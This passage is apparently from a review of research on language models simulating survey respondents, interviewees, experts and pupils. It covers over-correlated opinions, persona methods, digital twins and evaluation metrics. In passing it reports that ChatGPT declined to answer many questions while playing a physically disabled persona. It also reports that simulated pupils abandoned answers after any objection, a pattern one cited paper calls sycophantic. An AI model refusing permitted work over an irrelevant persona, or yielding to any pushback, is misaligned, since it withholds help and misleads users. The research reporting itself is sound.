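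The researchers tested whether this was the whole explanation by adjusting the answers until each party's percentages matched the survey. After the adjustment, correlations between opinions on unrelated issues in the five-issue survey were still 1.21 times as strong in Qwen's answers as in people's, and 2.03 times as strong in Gemma's. Gemma must have linked the issues through something other than party, perhaps the ideology also included in the persona.

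Bang and colleagues describe their simulated public as a population of ideologues. Political scientists have long known that real people's opinions are less consistent. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their views issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is found mainly among people who follow politics closely.

Text prediction could produce this result, although none of these studies tests the idea. People who describe themselves in writing as strong Democrats or Republicans are probably more interested in politics than the average person who ticks that box in a survey. A model that has learned what such writers tend to say next would predict consistent views, which could be accurate for the writers but not for the survey respondents.

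### Why random answers are a poor remedy

Researchers can try to make a simulated public more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random by evening out their probabilities, or by adding a backstory or an instruction to avoid stereotypes. For Qwen, these changes brought the correlations closer to the human ones, but Bang and colleagues show that they did so mainly by making each simulated person less consistent.

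Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.2 among real people and 0.4 among simulated ones. If the simulated answers become so noisy that half of their variation is random, the measured correlation falls to 0.2. This matches the correlation among real people, but only because the answers now reflect the simulated people's underlying views less accurately. Those views are still too consistent.

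Asking respondents the same question twice reveals the difference. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between their first and second answers. With the usual remedies, Qwen reached only 33 to 59% of the human value on the five-issue survey. Over ten days, real respondents crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, which includes real changes of mind. Qwen's simulated respondents crossed it in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, although nothing had happened between the two answers. A researcher using them to study opinion change would find about twice as much as there really is.

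When the researchers made each simulated person answer consistently, the excess correlation returned. They measured it with a correlation error, which is the difference between the whole table of correlations in the simulated sample and the table for real people. Two human samples differ by 1.10 on this measure. Qwen's error was 1.46 to 1.87 with the common remedies, but it rose to between 2.24 and 2.54 once the answers were about as reliable as human ones.

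Not every model has this problem. Gemma concentrates its probability on one answer, so raising the temperature barely changes its answers. GPT-6.1 Sol was more consistent than people. With these models, the remedies do less to hide the excess correlation.

Reminding the models that real people often hold mixed views, to make their answers less stereotyped, reduced the correlations between unrelated issues by at most about 15%. It also made simulated members of the same party even more alike in every model and survey. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the spread within parties fell from 41% to 33% of the human value. The instruction seems to have moved all the simulated respondents towards the middle instead of giving them different mixtures of views.

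### Latent-predisposition personas

A real public varies because people differ from each other in lasting ways. Bang and colleagues therefore give each simulated person some peculiarities that stay the same from one question to the next. They call the result a latent-predisposition persona and build it in four steps:

1. They draw the person's traits at random. These are a level of interest in politics (25% high, 35% medium, 40% low), the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a deviation from their party's usual position on each issue. People with little interest in politics deviate most often, as Converse's account predicts, and highly interested people have no stated deviations.
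2. They write these traits into the persona prompt and read off the model's probability for each answer.
3. They sharpen the probabilities so that the person answers consistently. Each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/0.15}$, which turns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into about 97%, 3% and less than 1%.
4. They adjust the answers so that the percentages overall, and usually also within each party, match published survey tables.

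One example is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. His prompt describes him as noticeably more liberal on bank regulation, but noticeably more conservative on taxes, than people who share his general politics. He will therefore depart from the party line on the same issues each time someone asks him.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers made every kind of simulated person about 90% as reliable as real people and then measured the correlation error. The best alternative in the table is whichever other persona had the lowest error among those that could reach this reliability.

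| Model and survey | Latent-predisposition personas | Best alternative | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, five policy issues | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, five policy issues | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Gemma, federal spending | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

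The new personas had the lowest error in all six cases, although the advantage for Gemma on federal spending could be due to chance. The researchers chose the settings using Qwen on part of the five-issue survey and changed only the issue names for the other surveys, so the improvement carries over to new surveys and another model. Replacing the traits with irrelevant details such as hobbies gave a much higher error, so longer prompts do not explain the improvement.

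It is less clear how much the language model contributes. In another control, the researchers applied the random deviations directly to the answer probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt. This produced most of the improvement for Qwen (an error of 1.74, compared with 1.65 for the full method and 2.51 for plain demographic personas) but almost none for Gemma. With Qwen, the added variety therefore comes mostly from the researchers' random draws rather than from what the model knows about people. The deviations are also invented, unlike the details in a simulation built from an interview with a real person.

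The method leaves several problems unsolved:

- The correlation errors remain well above the difference between two human samples.
- The prompt has to name each issue. When the researchers left out veterans' care and taxes, Qwen's answers on those subjects were as strongly correlated with the others as they had been with plain demographic personas.
- The adjustment in the last step needs survey results for the same questions, so the full method cannot replace a survey on a new subject.
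- GPT-6.1 Sol improved when the adjustment used only overall percentages (an error of 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative). With percentages for each party, the new personas did worse than an alternative (2.22 and 1.91), because the model applied a deviation to every question on an issue.
- Simulated people still react too strongly to messages. News-style frames changed real people's answers by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and Qwen's by 0.64 with demographic personas and 0.39 to 0.48 with the new ones.

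All three surveys were also about American politics, where party is unusually important. The personas might need different traits in a country with many parties, or for opinions that have little to do with politics.

### Flattened and exaggerated at once

Researchers seem to disagree about how models represent groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models flatten identity groups. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang wrote in 2023 about caricature, in which a simulation emphasises a group's stereotypical features at the expense of the variety among its members. Chen and colleagues use "flattening" to mean washing out the differences between groups, and present over-determination as its opposite.

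Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate differences between groups from differences within them, because models can exaggerate the former and understate the latter at the same time. In all seven rows of the table on party differences, the gap between parties is too wide and the spread within parties is too narrow.

Both errors raise $\eta^2$. GPT-6.1 Sol makes the gap between parties 2.23 times as wide and the spread within parties 0.41 times as large. The next table applies these errors, first separately and then together, to a hypothetical question where party explains 10% of the variation in people's answers.

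| Change to the human answers | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Wider gap between parties only | 36% |
| Narrower spread within parties only | 40% |
| Both | 77% |

A model that makes the members of each group too similar would therefore produce over-determination even if it got every group's average right. A high stereotyping index doesn't distinguish this error from an error in the averages, so a study should also report the gap between groups and the spread within them separately.

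A model that gives the most likely answer for each person can either exaggerate or erase the gap between two groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would answer yes, the model answers yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, so a 10-point gap becomes 100 points. If 70% and 60% would answer yes, the model answers yes for everyone and the gap disappears. Studies that use different questions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model exaggerates or erases group differences.

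Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's Lithuanian workplace survey shows that models do not always exaggerate the average differences between groups. They changed only one field in an employee's profile and had 37 models fill in the questionnaire again. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the models' answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations of the human answers, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44, though only 15 real employees had just a secondary education. Switching gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the human data showed no clear gender difference.

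This is good evidence against the idea that models exaggerate every group difference. It does not rule out over-determination, because the simulated employees were also too similar to each other. In the median model, the standard deviation of answers to a question was 55% of the human value for work performance and 47% for engagement with work. When answers vary this little, a role difference as large as the one among real employees would explain a larger share of the variation.

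The subject of the questions probably matters too. Political parties have official positions and supporters who argue for them in public, so a model's training data contains far more text linking being a Republican to a view on taxes than linking being a manager to a view on organisational change. A direct test would ask the same simulated people political and workplace questions and compare the gap and the spread for each attribute.

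Using several models does not restore the missing variety. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all 37 models' answers for each employee, the result was less similar to the human data than any single model's answers (0.56 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.81 for the best model). The same employees' real answers scored 0.89. A statistical simulation with no language model, fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82, so even the best model captured little about these people beyond what could be learned from their colleagues' answers.

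## Simulations of particular people built from interviews

Millions of people share the same age, sex, race and political party, so a model given only these details can only guess how such people tend to answer. Some researchers give the model far more, such as a transcript of one person talking about their life for two hours. If the model uses this information, its answers should be closer to that person's than to those of a typical member of the same groups.

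Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults this way in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The first version of their preprint used GPT-4o. They later repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 for a revised version, and the results below come from that version unless stated otherwise.

### From interview to agent

An AI interviewer conducted the interviews by voice in the summer of 2024. It asked 99 scripted questions, starting with the story of the participant's life, and added about 82 follow-up questions per interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The script came from an earlier interview study, the American Voices Project, so the team could not tailor it to their own tests.

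Participants then took four kinds of test:

- the core of the General Social Survey, with 177 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as religion, work and government spending
- a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism
- five economic games for real money, including one in which they divided $5 between themselves and another participant
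- five published experiments, such as one on how far people blame a nursing home employee who mixed up patients' medicines on purpose or by accident

Two weeks later, they took all the tests again.

To create an agent, the researchers put a person's transcript into a prompt with up to four test questions and told the model to answer exactly as this person would. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes the first version, in which GPT-4o also wrote notes on each participant from the viewpoint of experts such as an economist or a social psychologist. The researchers left these notes out for Opus 5.5 because they made no difference.

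Other agents received different information about the same people: five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party), a paragraph in which participants described themselves, their answers to other survey questions, or the interview and the survey answers together. No agent received the answer it had to predict.

### Normalised accuracy

People do not always answer a question the same way twice. After two weeks, participants repeated only 79.5% of their General Social Survey answers. Park and colleagues allow for this by dividing the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

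$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the agent matches}}{\text{share of their answers that the person repeats}}$$

Suppose an agent matches 102 of a person's 150 answers, or 68%, and the person repeats 120 of them when asked again, or 80%. The normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.85. The first version became famous for this figure, which is easy to misread as 85% of answers correct.

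An agent can also score fairly high without any knowledge of the person. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of answers, which is about 0.75 after normalising. Scores can exceed 1. If someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, two of their answers agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but an agent that always says yes is right 80% of the time and scores 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68).

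### What the interviews added

The table shows the Opus 5.5 results. For the games, the error is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the agent's choice and the person's.

| Information about the person | Survey accuracy | Normalised | Personality correlation | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
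| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey, demographic agents did barely better than always giving the most common answer, and the short self-description did not help. The interview added 9 points. If we rescale the results so that 0 is the score for always giving the most common answer and 1 is the participants' own consistency, demographic agents score about 0.05, interview agents 0.50, and agents with both sources 0.67.

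The agents clearly failed on the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and every agent's error was within about 0.01 of that. Giving agents more information about the person did not help. According to Stanford HAI, interview agents in the first version reached a normalised correlation of 66% on the games. With Opus 5.5, interview agents reach 48% and demographic agents reach 61%.

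Participants rarely stated their survey answers outright in the interviews. Opus 5.5 checked the transcripts of 200 participants against the 150 survey questions used for scoring, and found that participants had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and at least implied it for 41.4%. For example, one participant had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, which implied that they had no supervisor at work. Answers were stated or implied much more often for questions about facts and behaviour (70%) than for those about political attitudes and votes (26%). Most of the benefit of the interviews remained when a random 80% of each transcript was removed, with agents still matching 67.1% of answers.

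It is less clear that interviews make agents fairer to different groups. An earlier abstract of *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* reported that accuracy differed less across racial and ideological groups with interviews than with demographic descriptions. The revision measures the gap between the groups that agents predict best and worst. Across ideological groups, this gap was 7.9 points for demographic agents and 6.9 for interview agents, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 5.2 for agents with both interviews and survey answers, the same as the gap in participants' own consistency. Across racial groups, interviews doubled the gap, from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

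### Digital twins of a survey panel

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that imitates a specific person using extensive data about them. Toubia, Gui and colleagues' *Twin-2K-500* (2025) published such data for more than 2,000 Americans, who spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In a first test on held-out tasks, the twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency when they repeated the tasks.

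Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to hiring by algorithm or their willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

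| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The detailed data did not clearly improve accuracy over demographics. They did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

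Twins can rank people more accurately than demographic agents do without getting closer to people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic agents might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but each of their answers is one point off, as are the demographic agents' answers.

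### Why the two programmes report such different success

Part of the difference comes from what the results were compared with. The twins' accuracy was slightly higher in their disappointing second test (0.748) than in their promising first one (0.72), but the first test had no demographic baseline. The tasks also differed. Similarly, the normalised accuracy of 0.88 for Park and colleagues' interview agents is less impressive when compared with the 0.75 achieved by giving everyone the most common answer.

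The correlations measure different things. For personality, Park and colleagues correlate each person's five traits with the agent's five predictions, then average over people. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so an agent that gave everyone the same typical profile would do well on this measure. The same agent would score 0 on Peng and colleagues' measure, which compares people with each other on a single outcome. This helps explain how demographic agents could reach a correlation of 0.73 on personality even though their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample mean for everyone.

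But Park and colleagues' agents do seem to have learned more about individuals. On survey questions with ordered answers, agents given both interviews and survey data had a correlation of 0.64 with participants. This figure estimates the correlation between the continuous attitudes assumed to lie behind the answers, so it tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. If it compares people on each question, as such estimates normally do, it is still far above the twins' 0.20.

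The more important reason is probably how closely the personal data relate to the test. The interviews covered politics, religion, family, health and work, which are also subjects of the General Social Survey. Agents with survey data had even closer material, and could predict someone's view of sex before marriage from the person's view of sex between teenagers. The twins had to predict reactions to new articles, products and policies from personality scores and reasoning problems.

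Direct overlap between the interview and the survey also made some difference. Park and colleagues removed 27 of the 177 survey questions because the interviewer had asked nearly the same thing, for example whether the participant's mother had worked for at least a year. With those questions included, interview agents scored 2.9 points higher. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for judging AI copies of people, uses results from the first version of Park and colleagues' paper to estimate that an interview raises normalised accuracy by about 15 points over demographics. In the revision, the gain is about 11 points with Opus 5.5 and 12 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's similar gain suggests that a better model is not the main reason Park and colleagues had more success.

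The demographic baselines also differ. Park and colleagues gave their demographic agents five facts about each person, while Peng and colleagues gave theirs 14, including religion, income and marital status, which left less for the detailed data to add.

The two programmes' results agree more closely when their tests are more alike. In Park and colleagues' economic games, as in many of the twin studies, people make choices in unfamiliar situations, and personal detail did not improve predictions of the choices in these games. When Opus 5.5 searched the interview transcripts for evidence that would help predict someone's choice in a game, it found some in only 5.5% of cases.

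The twins' weakness may come partly from the data rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on the same personal data, and also gave it up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well without any such answers as this model did with about 180. A person's answers to 500 questions apparently contain little information about how they will react to something new.

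Outsiders can check the twin results because the data are public, but the interviews are withheld for privacy reasons. Three members of Park and colleagues' team founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though only after the study was designed and its data collected.

### Personas from films, shopping and surveys

Interviewing a thousand people is expensive, and many users of simulations only want to know how a group will answer. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses records of real individuals to simulate groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each person's film reviews, purchases or survey answers, wrote a short description of the person and guessed their demographics. To simulate a group such as women or people aged 30 to 49, the researchers took the 30 descriptions that the model had most confidently assigned to that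 group. For each description, the model estimated the probability of every answer to a survey question, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

They compared the result with the group's real answers using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |U(x) - S(x)|$$

Here $U(x)$ is the share of the real group that gives answer $x$, and $S(x)$ is the simulated share. If 60% of a group say yes and the simulation predicts 70%, the distance is 0.10. The baseline was a prompt that named only the group, such as "You are Male".

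On the General Social Survey, the baseline's distance was 0.151. Descriptions from film reviews gave 0.169 and those from shopping histories 0.163, so the personal detail made the portrayal slightly worse, partly because the model often put people in the wrong group. For descriptions from other surveys, the researchers knew the participants' real demographics, and assigning people to the correct groups reduced the distance in every comparison. This did not always beat the baseline. On the General Social Survey, it reduced the distance for descriptions from one opinion survey from 0.167 to 0.154, still above the baseline's 0.151.

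Personal data helped more when they came from the target survey. The researchers gave the model each respondent's real demographics and 80% of their answers to the General Social Survey, then tested it on the remaining questions. The distance was lower than the baseline in all three splits of the questions (0.111 vs. 0.131, 0.139 vs. 0.147, and 0.153 vs. 0.169). Most other results come from single runs, and all the surveys are American.

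This fits the comparison between interviews and twins, in that personal data help when they bear on the question. For groups, the people described must also be representative. Choosing the people whom the model can classify most confidently may make the sample less representative, because a man whose purchases make his sex obvious may be rather stereotypical.

### What personal detail corrects and what remains

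Demographic agents have the same faults as other simulated survey respondents, including over-determination, which means that they are too alike and their opinions depend too much on ideology. Park and colleagues tested how much interviews and survey answers correct this.

| Measure on the General Social Survey | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
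| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Adding personal detail reduced each error by roughly 60% and made the agents more individual. Demographic agents gave the same answer as an agent given no information about the person 75% of the time, and the same answer as the person 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers matched the no-information agent 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

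The twins' answers remained closer to those of demographic agents than to those of the people they represented, with average distances of 0.132 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of stereotyping, but an excellent forecaster could show the same pattern. If personal data can explain only 8% of the variation in people's answers (a correlation of about 0.29), the best possible guesses will stay near the group's average and far from many individuals. Such guesses are reasonable forecasts, but they vary too little to simulate a population.

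Even when an agent uses personal details from an interview, it may use them to put the participant in a more precise category, then infer the person's other views from that category. In one interview, a participant said "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and Opus 5.5 inferred a view on the death penalty from this. That is a sensible guess, but it would be wrong for a progressive who supports the death penalty and didn't mention it.

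Other errors have little to do with the person's group. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when their human counterparts did not. The twins also expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. These traits resemble those of a well-informed, agreeable assistant more than those of any demographic type, and they remained even when the model was given several hundred answers from a real person.

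## Playing experts, novices and children

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested tended to answer factual questions correctly even when the people they imitated did not. A faithful imitation would make the same mistakes as the person. Researchers can therefore use factual questions to test whether a persona changes what a model appears to know. If it does, playing an expert should raise the model's score and playing a child should lower it.

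### Children and specialists in 2023

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested two early chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), using prompts with phrases such as "If you were a 4-year-old".

One task was a gambling game in which Vicuna chose ten times between two slot machines and saw what each choice paid. The researchers described its choices with the formula

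$$P(\text{machine 1}) = \Phi(\beta_1 V + \beta_2 U)$$

where $V$ is how much better machine 1 seems to pay, $U$ is how much less certain its payout is, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. A player with a large $\beta_1$ sticks to the machine that has paid better, and a player with a large $\beta_2$ tries the less familiar one. As the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, $\beta_1$ rose, $\beta_2$ fell and Vicuna won more. From 20 to 60, its winnings showed no clear trend. Psychologists have also found that children explore more than adults, so the direction is right. But the researchers did not compare the personas with children playing the same game, so we can't tell whether a 7-year-old persona plays like a 7-year-old.

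Age had a much larger effect on descriptions. The chatbots described types of car in about 45 words without naming them, and an image-recognition model used the descriptions to identify photographs. The model was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT played a 2-year-old and 54.9% of the time when ChatGPT played a 20-year-old. The youngest personas mentioned things like the noise a car makes. ChatGPT's descriptions were also about twice as useful when it played an expert on the subject, such as a car mechanic for cars, as when it played an expert on something else.

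Vicuna also answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It scored highest when playing an expert in the subject of the question, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated one. The baselines were also personas, such as "person" and "average student", so the experiment can't show whether playing the right expert improves on the model's ordinary answers or playing the wrong one makes them worse.

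### Does "you are a physicist" raise accuracy?

Later studies compared expert personas with no persona. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no overall improvement.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, ran a larger test with nine open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They fixed some personas for each task, such as an expert in biology for biology questions. For others, they had a language model name a suitable expert for each question. The expert's field could be broad (history), focused (ancient history) or niche (Minoan civilisation).

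The persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best; focused experts improved its performance on 37% of tasks and harmed it on none. For Gemma 2 27B, niche experts harmed performance on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they helped. Across all models and tasks, focused and niche experts raised accuracy, while the gains from fixed and broad experts could be due to chance.

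This pattern may come from a hint in the persona rather than from expertise. "Expert in the properties of the ceiling function" reveals which piece of mathematics a question needs. A fair control would include the same hint without the persona, for example by stating the question's topic.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found instead that expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. In two models trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, every persona, relevant or not, improved scores for reasoning, coding and science, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the expertise.

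### Why sounding like an expert is different

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded each answer from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced it.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
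| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The expert roles made answers seem more expert but did not make them more accurate. When the role was chosen for the question, the answers were also longer and had more caveats and technical terms, which an LLM judge may score as depth.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows the same split within a single answer. Asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematics expert persona, it opened with a confident "So" but counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

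A persona prompt can affect the style of every sentence, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It could still help a model that has learned both a popular error and the truth, as the experiments on truthful personas suggest. But a post-trained model already answers as a well-informed assistant, so telling it that it is a physicist should do little to change its answer.

In medicine, the difference could mislead users about safety. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) found that LLM judges rated answers by medical personas as safer. But telling a model to be a cautious emergency physician did not reliably make it cautious. One version of HuatuoGPT, a medical model, scored slightly higher for risk-taking when told to be a cautious physician (0.72) than when told to be a bold one (0.69).

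### Names, colours and demographic groups

Irrelevant details can also change a model's score on a task. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name, such as Fatima or Victor, or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure uses the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical one, but the average effect was also negative. Instructions to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest models.

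Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, had already found much larger effects from demographic personas. They tested 19 personas on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When they asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly, it denied that physical disability affects mathematical ability. But it scored 33% lower on average when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors as a disabled person, it declined to answer, often citing the disability. The rest were ordinary mistakes, which a user would find harder to trace to the persona. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes hardly helped.

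This is an extreme case of over-determination, since the model treated group membership as predictive of an unrelated ability. The prompts may have encouraged this. One included an instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which implies that these differ from the model's own.

GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models. Gupta and colleagues report bias in 42% of its personas, meaning a significant drop on at least one of the 24 sets, but this can easily happen by chance. If each comparison had an independent 2.5% chance of a false drop, a persona with no effect would show at least one drop about 46% of the time. A stricter test would produce fewer false drops, but the 42% figure is weak evidence of a widespread problem in GPT-4-Turbo, although chance can't explain ChatGPT-3.5's loss of a third.

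Evidence about newer models is less direct. In the 2025 study, giving a favourite colour also reduced accuracy, although a colour doesn't suggest gender or ethnicity as a name can. A drop in accuracy when a name is given therefore need not reflect a stereotype. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare names from different groups with each other, as well as with no name.

### A lower score and the right mistakes

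A model should score lower when it plays a weak pupil. Teachers could practise on simulated pupils, and developers could use them to test tutoring software. For both purposes, the kind of mistake matters more than the number.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. For 182 − 125, this pupil works out 5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 2 = 6, and answers 63. The table gives two more problems.

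| Problem | Correct answer | This pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 182 − 125 | 57 | 63 |
| 341 − 127 | 214 | 226 |
| 386 − 142 | 244 | 244 |

The pupil gets the last problem right because it needs no borrowing. A simulated pupil who answered 53, 210 and 244 would get the same mark, but a teacher could not discover the faulty rule from those answers. A lower score alone therefore does not show that a simulation is faithful.

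Models asked to play a weak pupil do not always even score lower. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 100 school mathematics problems. A detailed prompt described a pupil who struggles with arithmetic and told the model to make realistic mistakes. In another condition, the model also reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the pupil better. The last column gives GPT-4o's rating, on a scale from 1 to 3, of how different the reasoning looked from a strong pupil's before any revision.

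| Model | Accuracy, no persona | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, revised | Contrast with strong pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% | 2.5 |
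| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.7 |

The paper's introduction says that most models' accuracy fell by less than 5%, but in the results, four of the seven models lost at least 12 points. The o1 model sounded like a struggling pupil but still got 99% of the answers right. Similarly, the expert personas sounded more expert without being more accurate. When the researchers also specified the simulated pupils' race, the gap in accuracy between weak and strong pupils shrank.

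Models show a similar weakness when they play less educated adults. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly in order of the persona's education, but by an average of only 0.7 percentage points for each step from uneducated to graduate level. The five steps together add up to 3.5 points, on tasks that include university-level physics and law. Real people with such different schooling would surely differ by far more.

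### Comparing simulated pupils with real ones

Researchers who compare models' mistakes with those of real students mostly find a poor match. *StudentSim* (2026) cites a study by Scarlatos and colleagues that found systematic differences in the share of problems solved and the type of error. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that models' unprompted errors on mathematics problems also do not match students' errors.

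*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared bugs written by GPT-4 with bugs written by students. Without guidance, GPT-4 produced an implausible mixture of bugs, but it produced realistic ones when the researchers told it which errors are common and how often they occur. In that case, much of the realism comes from the researchers' data about students rather than from what the model had learned about novices.

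*HACHIMI-II* (2026) builds such information into a simulator. It estimates what a particular learner knows from their earlier work, then limits the knowledge, reasoning and errors that the language model may use in the next answer. In simulated dialogues, it reproduced the learner's error 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best alternative. To count, an error had to match in the kind of knowledge involved, its location and its cause. This is a demanding standard, but the ratio doesn't show how often the simulator succeeds.

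Conversation creates further problems because a pupil has to keep a misconception from one turn to the next. Do and colleagues told seven models to play a pupil who had given a certain wrong answer. A teacher then addressed the misconception behind it, addressed a different misconception, or only said that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after each kind of feedback, the selective flip score is

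$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A pupil who improves only after relevant help would score 1. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic problems, the three shares were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73, which gives a score of 0.10. Qwen3 4B scored 0.01. The models corrected themselves after almost any objection, relevant or not.

The prompt did not name the misconception, so the models had to infer it from the wrong answer. The score also depends on an assumption about how pupils should react. Some real pupils would check their work and find the mistake if told only that they were wrong, so a faithful simulation might score below 1.

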